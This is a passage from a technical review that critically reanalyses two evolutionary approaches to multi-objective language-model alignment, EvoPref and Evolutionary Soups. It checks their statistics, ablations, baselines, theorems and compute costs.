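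The main measures concern diversity. Preference coverage is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeded 60%, a threshold the team chose as significantly better than chance. The collapse rate is the share of prompts with more than 90% template similarity, meaning that the responses follow almost the same template. The table gives medians over the 30 runs, in percent.

| Method | Coverage | Collapse rate | RewardBench | TruthfulQA | Safe responses |
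|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1 | 23.3 | 74.9 | 51.8 | 89.2 |
| ORPO | 70.0 | 20.6 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 89.7 |
| CMA-ES | 72.5 | 18.1 | 74.0 | 51.1 | 88.8 |
| MOEA/D | 76.9 | 15.5 | 74.5 | 52.5 | 90.1 |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2 | 14.1 | 74.8 | 52.9 | 90.7 |
| EvoPref | 82.5 | 11.0 | 75.5 | 53.3 | 91.2 |

The abstract reports gains over ORPO of 18% in coverage and 47% in collapse. These are relative figures; the absolute differences are 12.5 and 9.6 percentage points. EvoPref also had higher coverage than ORPO (79.8% versus 67.1%) on 500 real user queries from WildChat, a dataset not used to train either method.

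Neither measure directly shows whether a method serves people with different preferences. Coverage counts clusters of prompts rather than groups of people. The collapse rate depends on wording, so a policy that declines every dangerous request in the same polite sentence counts as collapsed, while a policy that always favours the same values in different wording does not.

The coverage figures also don't quite fit their definition. With 50 clusters, one model's coverage must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 such values must be a whole number, but DPO's is 67.1%. Each run's figure must therefore be an average over something else, such as repeated evaluations.

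On RewardBench, EvoPref's lead over ORPO is half a point. The effect size is 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen EvoPref run beats a randomly chosen ORPO run about two times in three. The team calls this difference significant after Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter when there are many comparisons. But applying Holm's procedure to their seven uncorrected p-values gives a different result:

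| EvoPref compared with | Uncorrected p | Corrected p, as published | Corrected p, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| ORPO | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| MOEA/D | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.054 |

The procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on, and keeps each corrected value at least as large as the one before it. DPO, IPO and KTO have the three smallest values, so ORPO's 0.018 is multiplied by three. EvoPref's lead over its three closest competitors on RewardBench is just short of significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The diversity results have much smaller p-values and don't depend on this correction.

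### What the ablations show

The team also removed parts of EvoPref one at a time and changed the population size, again with 30 runs each.

| Variant | RewardBench (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoPref | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Without the archive | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Without crowding distance | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Without crossover | 74.7 | 79.0 |
| Population of 8 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| Population of 64 | 75.7 | 84.2 |
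| Random | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Removing either the archive or crowding distance eliminates most of the full system's 13.7-point lead over the random variant. The two losses add up to 23.8 points, which is more than the entire lead, so the archive and crowding distance evidently depend on each other.

Without its archive, EvoPref has lower coverage than MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, which used 32 weight vectors or a population of 32. Its archives held 187 adapters on average. EvoPref's lead over the other multi-objective algorithms may therefore come mainly from returning more policies, and a fair test would give those algorithms an archive too.

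Tuning might also explain EvoPref's lead. The team chose EvoPref's settings in a preliminary analysis on validation data, and changing a single setting often lowers coverage by about as much as the whole lead over SMS-EMOA. With an initial σ of 0.001 instead of 0.01, EvoPref's coverage is 78.2%, the same as SMS-EMOA's. With five grid divisions instead of ten, it is 77.8%. The comparison is informative only if the other algorithms were tuned with similar care.

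### An archive against a single model

The comparison with gradient methods has a more serious problem, because each run of DPO or ORPO returns one model. 187 adapters will naturally produce more varied responses than one model, whatever method created them. Pooling their responses lowers the collapse rate even if each adapter answers in its own rigid style. The pooled figures don't measure how varied the responses are for a user who gets only one adapter from the archive.

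The definition of coverage suits a single model and can be extended to an archive in several ways. If a cluster counts as covered whenever any adapter passes 60%, luck alone can raise coverage. An accuracy of 60% is significantly better than chance only with about 70 or more test items per cluster. With 70 items, an adapter whose true accuracy is 55% passes about one time in five. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such adapters would pass about nine times in ten. Adapters tested on the same items make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller but would still favour the archive.

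CMA-ES is easier to compare fairly with ORPO because both return one model. (The CMA-ES used must be a simplified version, since a full covariance matrix for 6.8 million weights would have 46 trillion entries.) CMA-ES's coverage is only 2.5 points higher than ORPO's, and its RewardBench score is a point lower. This suggests that most of EvoPref's 12.5-point lead comes from having several objectives and many policies, rather than from evolution itself.

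Gradient methods can have those advantages too. Several methods in the previous section produce a range of policies or a policy that accepts any preference vector, but the tables include none of them. Guo and colleagues argue that one of these, Rewarded Soups, reaches only convex parts of the front, but they did not run it. Other published comparisons are much broader. In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested their method against 15 recent baselines, with 16 objectives and 200 preferences.

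The tables also omit the untuned base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It can already follow instructions, so without its scores readers can't tell how much any of the methods improved it. The random variant gives a rough idea. Its coverage of 68.8% is higher than DPO's and only 1.2 points below ORPO's, so much of the coverage may have existed before any training.

### The thesis version

The first author's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), includes the control that the paper lacks. Its system is also called EvoPref but differs in most details. The thesis version uses Llama-3-8B and runs for 200 generations. Its two objectives are an alignment reward and the distance between each adapter's behaviour and its nearest neighbour's. Crossover swaps half of the parents' adapter blocks, which avoids the cross terms if each block includes both factors of a matrix.

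Coverage also has a different meaning here. It is the share of cells filled in a 75-cell grid spanning the range of behaviour, so the coverage figures can't be compared with those in the paper.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | 34.7 | 0.88 |
| DPO, 28 models with different seeds | 54.3 | 0.86 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 63.8 | 0.85 |
| Group DPO | 68.4 | 0.84 |
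| EvoPref, 28 adapters | 81.7 | 0.83 |

Training DPO 28 times with different random seeds raises coverage by 19.6 points, which is 42% of the gap between a single DPO model and EvoPref. These models were all trained with the same objective, and none were selected for variety. If the effect is similar in the paper's experiment, a comparison with 187 ORPO models would remove much of EvoPref's lead over ORPO, although training that many would take far more compute.

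Guo attributes the remaining gap to evolutionary search with selection for diversity. But this version of EvoPref was rewarded directly for differences in behaviour, which coverage measures, while DPO had no incentive to produce them. The thesis also calls multi-objective RLHF the strongest non-evolutionary baseline and gives EvoPref's lead over it as 17.9 points, but EvoPref's lead over Group DPO in the same table is 13.3 points.

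Mean reward falls in every row as coverage rises. The best single adapter reaches 0.87, close to DPO, so a user who gets that adapter loses little. But the paper's claim that EvoPref never gives up quality for diversity doesn't hold for the average adapter in the thesis.

### Tests that reuse the search's scorers

Two of the paper's four quality tests overlap with the scores that guided the search. One is the safety test, in which Llama Guard's errors may favour EvoPref, as the section on picking a policy noted. EvoPref leads ORPO in that test by 1.5 points, or seven or eight of the 500 prompts. The selected adapter, EvoPref-Best, does better, with 31 unsafe responses against about 51 for ORPO. It also leads ORPO by 91.2% to 86.4% on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that the search did not use. This is better evidence that the gain extends to new prompts, but if Llama Guard judged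 those responses too, its errors may also favour EvoPref there.

The honesty score has a simpler problem, which is that the full TruthfulQA test of 817 questions includes the 100 that the search used in every generation. EvoPref's lead over ORPO is 1.8 points, or about 15 questions. An improvement of 15 questions on those 100 would account for the whole lead, without any gain on the other 717. Reporting the score on those 717 separately would show whether honesty improved beyond the questions used in the search. The gradient methods trained on HH-RLHF pairs and had no access to these questions or to Llama Guard's labels, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training signal.

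EvoPref's lead is smallest on RewardBench and MT-Bench, which don't share this problem. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations, EvoPref scores 7.62, compared with 7.58 for ORPO.

### How varied is the archive?

The archive's size is the most striking evidence of variety, but some of the 187 adapters may differ only through noise. About 64 of them are in the group the team calls helpfulness-dominant, with helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85. If the grid had cells 0.1 wide on each objective, this group could occupy at most 40 cells, even if honesty ranged from 0 to 1. The cells must therefore be narrower, probably because the grid covers only the range of scores found. If harmlessness runs from about 0.75 to 0.96, each cell is about 0.02 wide on that objective. The standard error of a harmlessness score on 256 prompts is also about 0.02, so two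 equally harmless adapters will often be placed in different cells.

Guo and colleagues report that 23% of archive members lie in regions of objective space that no gradient run reached. This is evidence of novelty if the scores hold up on new prompts. But it also means that gradient runs reached the regions containing the other 77%, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that gradient methods cluster in a narrow region.

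Helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.67 across the archive, which the team interprets as a conflict between the two objectives. Some of this correlation comes from selection, because discarding dominated policies removes those that score poorly on both objectives. This produces a negative correlation even between unrelated scores. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring agreement between reward models before any training.

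The team also read 100 randomly sampled responses and found that the gradient-trained models repeated phrases and structures, while different archive members gave concise, cautious or thorough answers. None of the objectives targeted these styles. The observation is informal, but it is closer than the collapse rate to what a user would notice.

### Can 1,600 evaluations tune 6.8 million weights?

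EvoPref has more than 4,000 adapter weights for every candidate it scores. Korotyshova and colleagues searched over only about 1,800 numbers in total for a model of this size.

In a genetic algorithm, scores affect the weights only by determining which candidates survive and reproduce. Choosing 32 survivors from 64 candidates conveys at most 61 bits of information, where one bit is a single yes-or-no decision. Each of the 32 children has two parents, and choosing each parent by comparing two adapters adds at most 64 bits in total. The maximum comes to about 6,000 bits over 50 generations. A single DPO gradient step provides a number for each of the 6.8 million weights.

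EvoPref's results are still possible. Evolution strategies have improved models with billions of weights using populations of 30, probably because only a few directions in weight space matter. But those methods combine the graded scores of the whole population into each step, which uses more of the information in the scores. It is therefore surprising that a genetic algorithm with so few evaluations reportedly matches ORPO on RewardBench for the same compute. This result in particular needs independent confirmation.

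### The theory and its constants

The theoretical case for EvoPref starts from Dang, Opris and Sudholt's work on why dominance alone can fail. Guo and colleagues add a formula for the coverage a search should reach. It assumes that all preference modes have equally large basins (the regions from which a search leads to a given mode) and that the initial population is spread evenly across these basins. They acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice.

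The formula's stated result is a coverage of 0.80, but with the paper's own values it gives about 0.33. It gives 0.80 only if the constant c is 1. The difference matters because 0.80 looks like a successful prediction of the measured 82.5%, while 0.33 would be a clear failure. Even a close match would be weak support, because the measured figure counts clusters of prompts rather than preference modes.

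The thesis has a more detailed bound. For γ, the degree to which real choices depart from the standard model, n preference pairs, μ adapters and G generations, coverage falls short of the best attainable level by at most

c₁ √( γ log(1/δ) / n ) + c₂ / √μ + c₃ e^(−λG),

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 52,000 pairs and 32 adapters, nearly all of the bound comes from the middle term, which is 0.177 × c₂. Guo writes that the bound predicts a shortfall of about 0.13 and that the observed one is 0.133. The theorem itself doesn't fix c₂. A value of 0.74 gives 0.13, and a value of 1 gives 0.18. The observed shortfall also depends on an assumed best attainable coverage of 95%, which no experiment can measure directly. The agreement therefore does little to confirm the theory.

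### Stated limits and independent checks

Guo and colleagues tested models with seven billion parameters and mention similar trends in preliminary experiments with 13 billion. They concede that well-tuned gradient training may produce a competitive single policy faster. However, EvoPref uses less memory, peaking at 24 gigabytes compared with 40 for DPO and ORPO.

There is no sign yet of an independent replication. EvoPref is not in the 2026 *List of Accepted Papers* (149 full papers) or *List of Accepted Posters* (160 contributions) of GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation. It may be under review elsewhere. In July 2026, an automated index listed no maintained code and no citations for the work of Guo and colleagues. The thesis is the only later account of EvoPref found so far, and it describes a different system.

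Repeating the main comparison, the ablations and the tests of individual settings would take about 600 runs, or 28,800 GPU-hours if each used the full budget. A much smaller study could answer the most important question by training several ORPO or MO-ODPO policies with different preference weights, giving EvoPref the same total compute, reducing its archive to the same number of policies, and scoring both sets on new prompts with scorers that neither method had used.

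## Evolutionary Soups: evolving how expert models are mixed

EvoPref searches over millions of adapter weights. A search can be much smaller if it starts from models that already have the desired skills and looks only for the best way to combine them. This approach is called evolutionary model merging, and Evolutionary Soups builds on it.

### Searching for a merging recipe

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started from three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. Write τₖ for the difference between the weights of model k and those of Mistral-7B. The merged model has roughly the weights

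θ = θ_base + Σₖ λₖτₖ,

where λₖ sets how strongly model k contributes. Each model also has a density, which is the share of its weight changes that the merge keeps. The recipe therefore has only six numbers. CMA-ES tried 1,000 recipes and scored each one on 1,069 problems, counting an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

The merged model solved 52.0% of 250 separate test problems, compared with 30.0% for the best of the three original models, 35.2% for the same merging method with standard settings, and 43.2% for the best model fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems. The three values of λ added up to nearly 2, so the best recipe amplified the models' changes instead of averaging them. Giving groups of layers their own settings did not notably improve the results, which Akiba and colleagues attributed to the small dataset. They optimised a single score,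 so the search produced one model rather than a Pareto front.

Mencattini and colleagues, whose lower-compute scoring method appears in the section on scoring, treat each task as a separate objective and select with an algorithm such as NSGA-II. They merged four models fine-tuned for Italian, English, German and Dutch, and the result beat each of them in its own language, by 4 percentage points in English and 19 in Dutch. These objectives evidently supported each other, which makes a front less useful. In the test on Japanese mathematics, the model they merged using the lower-compute scoring was less accurate than one evolved on the full data.

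Because there are so few numbers to set, other search methods can compete with evolution. Li, Di and colleagues (2024), in *It's Morphing Time*, searched over weights and densities with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the merges scored so far and uses it to choose the next merge, in this case the one with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, compared Bayesian optimisation with random search. They merged models for instruction following and mathematics, and in some tests added a third model for code. The table shows part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over ten runs. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

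| Merge | Numbers to set | Hypervolume, Bayesian | Hypervolume, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, one mix for all layers | 1 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Two models, four blocks of layers | 4 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| Three models, one mix for all layers | 2 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Three models, four blocks of layers | 8 | 0.063 | 0.029 |

Bayesian optimisation won 11 of the 12 comparisons in the study, and its lead was generally larger when there were more parameters to set. The design gave it a small advantage, since it scored 104 to 118 merges against 100 for random search and its starting points included the unmerged models. Agarwal and colleagues did not test an evolutionary algorithm, and their objectives were benchmark scores, not reward models. Still, scoring a merge took only four to nine minutes in typical runs, so a developer with a few parameters to tune has little reason to start with evolution.

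### A network that sets the mix

A merging recipe applies the same mix to every prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that the best mix depends on the prompt, because dangerous questions need more caution than harmless ones. To measure this, they generated responses to each prompt with many mixes of expert models and kept the mix that scored best for a given preference vector. On a task that trades helpfulness against safety, with equal weights, choosing the mix for each prompt raised the average weighted sum from 0.582 to 0.655. On a summarisation task, the largest gain was 25%.

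These gains overstate how much adapting the mix to the prompt helps. The baseline used the user's preference weights as its mix, which may not be the best fixed mix. Choosing the best of many responses also raises the score by itself. The gain was 6% even for a user who cares only about helpfulness, for whom the helpfulness expert should nearly always be the best choice.

Evolutionary Soups replaces the recipe with a small gating network that computes a mix for each token at each layer. Building the system takes two stages. In the first, developers train one expert per objective with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Each expert is a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on the feed-forward blocks of a shared, frozen base model. In the second stage, they freeze the experts and evolve the gating network. At each layer, the model computes

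output = F(h) + Σᵢ λᵢ(h) · Δᵢ(h).

Here h is the internal state for the current token after the attention step, F is the frozen feed-forward block, and Δᵢ is the correction from expert i's adapter. The gating network takes h as input and outputs the mixing weights λᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to one. All layers use the same gating network, but h changes from layer to layer, so the mix can change too. For a token in a dangerous request, for example, the network might weight two experts equally in an early layer and give the safety expert 90% of the weight in a late one.

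For LLaMA-2-7B, the network takes 4,096 numbers as input and has 256 hidden units and one output per expert. That makes about 1.05 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as an EvoPref adapter. Kong and colleagues turn the outputs into mixing weights with entmax, a relative of softmax that can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. They argue that this lets a policy reproduce a single expert exactly. But with their setting (α = 1.2) and two experts, an expert's weight drops to zero only when its output is at least 5 lower than the other's. Softmax would already give the other expert 99.3% of the weight at that point, so the choice of entmax probably makes little difference.

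The user's preference vector is not an input to the gating network, so each network gives one policy with one trade-off.

### The evolutionary search

The search starts from random gating networks. To make a child, the program takes each weight from one of two parents at random and adds normally distributed noise to some of the weights. It scores parents and children together on 1,024 fresh prompts and selects with the greedy hypervolume rule. On the two-objective task, it keeps 20 networks for 30 generations. On the two three-objective tasks, it keeps 40 networks, for 80 generations on one task and 105 on the other. If each generation has as many children as parents, the smallest of these searches generates about 1.2 million responses, three times as many as an EvoPref run.

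Crossover has a weakness here similar to the one in EvoPref. Two parent gating networks with the same hidden units in a different order behave identically, but a child that takes its weights at random from both can behave quite differently from either parent. Early in the search, when the parents are unrelated, crossover therefore acts mostly as a large mutation.

The search can tolerate this because every gating network, even a random one, mixes competent experts. Its first generation is already a set of usable policies, whereas EvoPref has to find new behaviour by changing adapter weights at random. Evolutionary Soups is therefore a hybrid in which gradient training gives the experts their abilities and evolution learns only when to use which expert. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the experts limit what the mixtures can achieve, including how safe they can be. A good result is thus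 evidence that evolution can tune a mixture, which is a weaker claim than that it can align a model.

### What the theorems establish

Kong and colleagues support the design with three theorems. The first is that the policy chosen for a preference vector is at least as good for that vector as any other policy in the evolved set. This is true of any method that stores several policies and picks the best one. The theorem would guarantee the best attainable policy only if the evolved set contained the true front, which nobody can check.

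The second theorem concerns what gating networks can express. A fixed mix is a gating network that always gives the same output, so allowing the mix to vary cannot make the best attainable policy worse. The claim that varying the mix makes new trade-offs possible relies partly on the experiment with the best mix per prompt. Even if these trade-offs exist, 30 generations of evolution may not find them.

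The third theorem has two parts. The first is the bound ρᵀ, mentioned in the section on scoring, on an inferior candidate's chance of surviving T generations by luck. For scores between 0 and 1 and n prompts per generation,

ρ = 2 · exp(−2nδ²),

where δ is how far the candidate's true score lies below a threshold. With 1,024 prompts, ρ is 0.012 for a gap of 0.05 and 0.88 for a gap of 0.02, and below about 0.018 the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The bigger problem is the threshold, which is the lowest score on that objective among all non-dominated candidates. If the most helpful policy on the front has a safety score of 0.03, the safety threshold is at most 0.03. A candidate that scores 0.3 on both objectives then passes on safety, and it passes on helpfulness too if the safest policy is unhelpful enough, even when a policy at (0.6, 0.6) dominates it. Scoring candidates again on fresh prompts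 should still remove it quickly, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

The second part is the claim that the retained set never loses hypervolume on a given batch of prompts. The section on selection gave a counterexample. The claim would hold if the greedy rule always found the best possible set, and Kong and colleagues state that it does so for up to three objectives. The same counterexample shows that it does not always do so, and the shortfall can be much larger than it was there. Suppose the program may keep two of the policies (0.2, 1.0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.2), with the reference point at −0.1 on both objectives. The greedy rule takes the balanced policy first, because it covers 0.36 against 0.33 for each of the others, and ends with a hypervolume of 0.51. Keeping the two outer policies would give 0.57.

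### Results on three tasks

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and three tasks. Beaver trades helpfulness against safety on prompts that are often dangerous. Summary's objectives for news summaries are quality, faithfulness and similarity in meaning to the source. Assistant combines harmlessness, helpfulness and humour in conversation. Reward models supplied all the scores, and the test prompts were new.

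Kong and colleagues compared their system with four other methods that can serve any preference vector without retraining. Rewarded Soups averages the experts' weights. MOD runs the experts side by side and combines their predictions for each token. RiC (Rewards-in-Context) writes the requested rewards into the prompt of a single model. HoE, the hierarchical-experts method of Li, Du and colleagues, also uses learned networks to mix adapters but trains those networks with gradients. MORLHF, which needs a separate training run for each preference vector, served as a reference. The table gives scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over 11 preference vectors for Beaver and 21 for the other tasks.

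| Method | Beaver, weighted sum | Beaver, Tchebyshev distance | Summary, weighted sum | Summary, Tchebyshev distance | Assistant, weighted sum | Assistant, Tchebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.665 | 0.200 | 0.701 | 0.169 |
| MOD | 0.751 | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.700 | 0.169 |
| RiC | 0.491 | 0.467 | 0.585 | 0.318 | 0.671 | 0.215 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.189 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.690 | 0.179 |
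| MORLHF | 0.709 | 0.236 | 0.659 | 0.268 | 0.746 | 0.165 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.135 | 0.730 | 0.159 | 0.732 | 0.149 |

Evolutionary Soups has the lowest Tchebyshev distance on every task and the highest weighted sum on two. Kong and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement of about 20% over the other controllable methods. This figure fits only the Tchebyshev distance, which is 28% lower than the best rival's on Beaver, 20% lower on Summary and 12% lower on Assistant. The weighted sum improves by 3%, 9% and 4% on the same tasks.

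MORLHF stays ahead on the weighted sum for Assistant. Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen experts, since MORLHF can change the whole model for each preference. They treat MORLHF as an upper bound, but on Beaver, with all the weight on safety, it scored 0.65 on safety while Rewarded Soups scored 0.96. For this preference, Rewarded Soups runs only the safety expert, which was trained for the same goal as MORLHF, so individual MORLHF runs seem to have gone wrong.

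The RiC baseline has a similar problem. On Beaver, its results for all the preference vectors are close to what a single very helpful but unsafe policy would score, so it hardly responded to the preferences. Kong and colleagues attribute its irregular results to instability in RiC itself. Only Evolutionary Soups and Rewarded Soups have results for three random seeds, so it is unknown how much the other methods vary between runs.

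### Giving every method the same choice

The study also measures the methods differently. For each preference vector, it scores Evolutionary Soups on the best-matching policy in its set. It scores every other method on the policy produced for that vector, even if another of that method's policies would suit the user better. But a developer could just as well score 11 Rewarded Soups mixtures in advance and let the program choose among them.

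The published figures allow an estimate of what this would change on Beaver. One minus the weighted sum is the total weighted shortfall from a perfect score, and the Tchebyshev distance is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, so a policy's scores can be calculated from these two figures. The Rewarded Soups mixture for the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores about 0.06 on helpfulness and 0.96 on safety. For a user with the vector (0.3, 0.7), that mixture has a weighted sum of 0.690, but the study gave this user a different mixture with a weighted sum of 0.651.

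| Method | Weighted sum on Beaver, as published | Weighted sum with a free choice among the method's own policies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| MOD | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| MORLHF | 0.709 | 0.813 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.776 |

Where the figures don't show which shortfall belongs to which objective, the last column uses the interpretation that is worse for the method. Choosing by test scores slightly inflates the other methods' results. Even so, more than half of the lead over Rewarded Soups disappears, and MORLHF overtakes Evolutionary Soups. Much of the published advantage on this measure therefore comes from choosing among stored policies, which doesn't require evolution.

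Evolutionary Soups still offers a real gain for users who want a balance. With equal preference weights, it reaches a weighted sum of 0.613, compared with 0.517 for Rewarded Soups. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between a nearly pure helpfulness expert and a nearly pure safety expert would give 0.514, so averaging the model weights is barely better on this task. The Tchebyshev distance at equal preference weights is 0.203 for Evolutionary Soups and 0.344 for Rewarded Soups. Choosing freely among the Rewarded Soups mixtures would probably lower the second figure only to about 0.31.

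Evolution does not improve results on this measure for users with strong preferences. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.3, the weighted sum of Evolutionary Soups falls in a straight line, as it would if one policy served all four preference vectors. The same pattern appears from 0.7 to 1. Two policies thus seem to serve eight of the eleven vectors, and they score almost exactly the same as the single experts.

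This pattern also means that the main gain on Beaver doesn't support the argument that evolution succeeds because it reaches dents in the front, where weighted sums select no policies. At equal weights, a weighted sum selects the balanced policies over those at both ends of the front, so the balanced policies don't lie in a dent. Perhaps a mix that varies between tokens and layers simply works better than a fixed one.

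The hypervolume comparison is also biased, because the evolved sets hold up to 20 or 40 policies, while the other methods were measured at 11 or 21 preference vectors. If n policies are evenly spaced along a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), their hypervolume is 1/(2(n − 1)) less than the full area under the front. This shortfall is 0.050 for 11 policies and 0.026 for 20, so the larger set gains about 0.024 without containing any better policies. On Beaver, Evolutionary Soups has a hypervolume of 0.807 and HoE has 0.603, so a gain of that size would explain only about a tenth of the gap. Kong and colleagues report that their system ranks first or second in hypervolume on all three tasks, but they give exact figures only for Beaver.

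### Ablations on two base models

Kong and colleagues tested three variants of their system on Beaver with LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. One selects with NSGA-II's crowding distance. Another computes a single mix from the prompt and uses it in every layer. The third uses gradients instead of evolution.

| Variant | LLaMA, weighted sum | LLaMA, hypervolume | Qwen, weighted sum | Qwen, hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
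| Full system | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.888 |
| Crowding distance | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.879 |
| One mix for all layers | 0.750 | 0.654 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| Gradient training | 0.743 | 0.603 | 0.797 | 0.846 |

In this single-task comparison, the greedy hypervolume rule achieves a slightly higher hypervolume than crowding distance on both models. The test favours the greedy rule, which selects for hypervolume measured from the same reference point. The weighted sum differs by only 0.004, which users would hardly notice.

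Kong and colleagues call gating at every layer and evolutionary optimisation decisive, but the importance of gating at every layer depends on the base model. Using one mix for all layers lowers hypervolume by 0.153 on LLaMA but by 0.017 on Qwen, where the weighted sum falls by 0.0015. The large drop on LLaMA may also be partly due to a failure of the search. A network with one mix per prompt could imitate either expert, yet it scored 0.750, below the 0.764 that Rewarded Soups reaches when it can choose freely among its mixtures.

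Comparing Evolutionary Soups with the gradient variant does not isolate the effect of evolution. Kong and colleagues took the variant's results from HoE, and the LLaMA figures match those of the HoE baseline. HoE has its own networks for context and preferences, so it differs from Evolutionary Soups in more than the training method. On Beaver, HoE also used 10 GPU-hours after the experts were ready, compared with 30 for evolution. A fair test would train the same gating network with gradients for the same time, using both the Tchebyshev distance and the weighted sum.

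Only the full system has results from several seeds in this table, and its hypervolume varies by just 0.001. But the published settings list the three seeds under response generation, so they may have been used to repeat only the final test and not the evolution. In that case, the variation between searches is unknown.

Two further experiments failed. In the first, the program also kept a second front based on each survivor's average score over all its batches, and retained only candidates on both fronts. The results got worse. This experiment is not a clean test of averaging a survivor's scores, as recommended in the section on scoring, because the program also gave older candidates a bonus that grew with age. Kong and colleagues blame the bonus and the strict requirement to be on both fronts for blocking promising children.

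In the second, they trained the evolved networks further with PPO, which improved some and damaged others. They take this as a sign that the search had nearly converged. This is weak evidence, because their procedure trains each network for the preference vector that suits it best. With a weighted sum, that vector always puts all the weight on the network's strongest objective, so a balanced policy would probably become less balanced.

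### A check with a different judge

The same reward models guided the evolution and produced the test scores. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to these models and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate some Beaver responses. They describe the agreement between its ratings and the reward models' scores as close.

The check covers only ten prompts, with three responses to each. The program picked the three policies anew for every prompt, so the ratings don't describe any policy that a user would get. Across the 30 responses, the correlation between the reward model's scores and Claude's is about 0.85 for safety but only about 0.5 for helpfulness. Both give clearly different safety scores to refusals and to advice on, say, breaking into a house, but they can disagree badly on helpfulness. For a prompt about whether it is safe to fire a gun in a city, the reward model scored two responses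 at 0.69 and 0.36 for helpfulness, while Claude rated them 0.82 and 0.83. The reward model also gave 0.82 to a response denying that people can buy weapons illegally on the dark web, which Claude rated at 0.30. Errors like these would affect the evolution as well as the test. Kong and colleagues leave a full human evaluation to future work.

### What the system costs

All the training ran on Nvidia B200 processors. The table gives the GPU-hours for each method, including the experts where it needs them.

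| Method | Beaver | Summary | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups and MOD | 25 | 50 | 77 |
| HoE | 35 | 80 | 177 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 55 | 170 | 277 |
| MORLHF, 11 or 21 policies | 115 | 320 | 509 |

Evolutionary Soups uses less compute than MORLHF only if a developer needs enough different policies. A MORLHF run took about 10 GPU-hours on Beaver, 15 on Summary and 24 on Assistant, so the two methods use equal compute at 5 policies for Beaver and about 11 for each of the others. Evolutionary Soups uses more than three times as many GPU-hours as Rewarded Soups. Kong and colleagues expect that tasks with many objectives would need larger populations, which would increase the compute further.

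Running the system also takes somewhat more work than running an ordinary model. A developer can merge a normal adapter into the base weights once, but here the mix changes with every token, so all the experts have to stay loaded and active. The extra memory is negligible for two or three experts, since each adds 0.19 gigabytes to the base model's 14.
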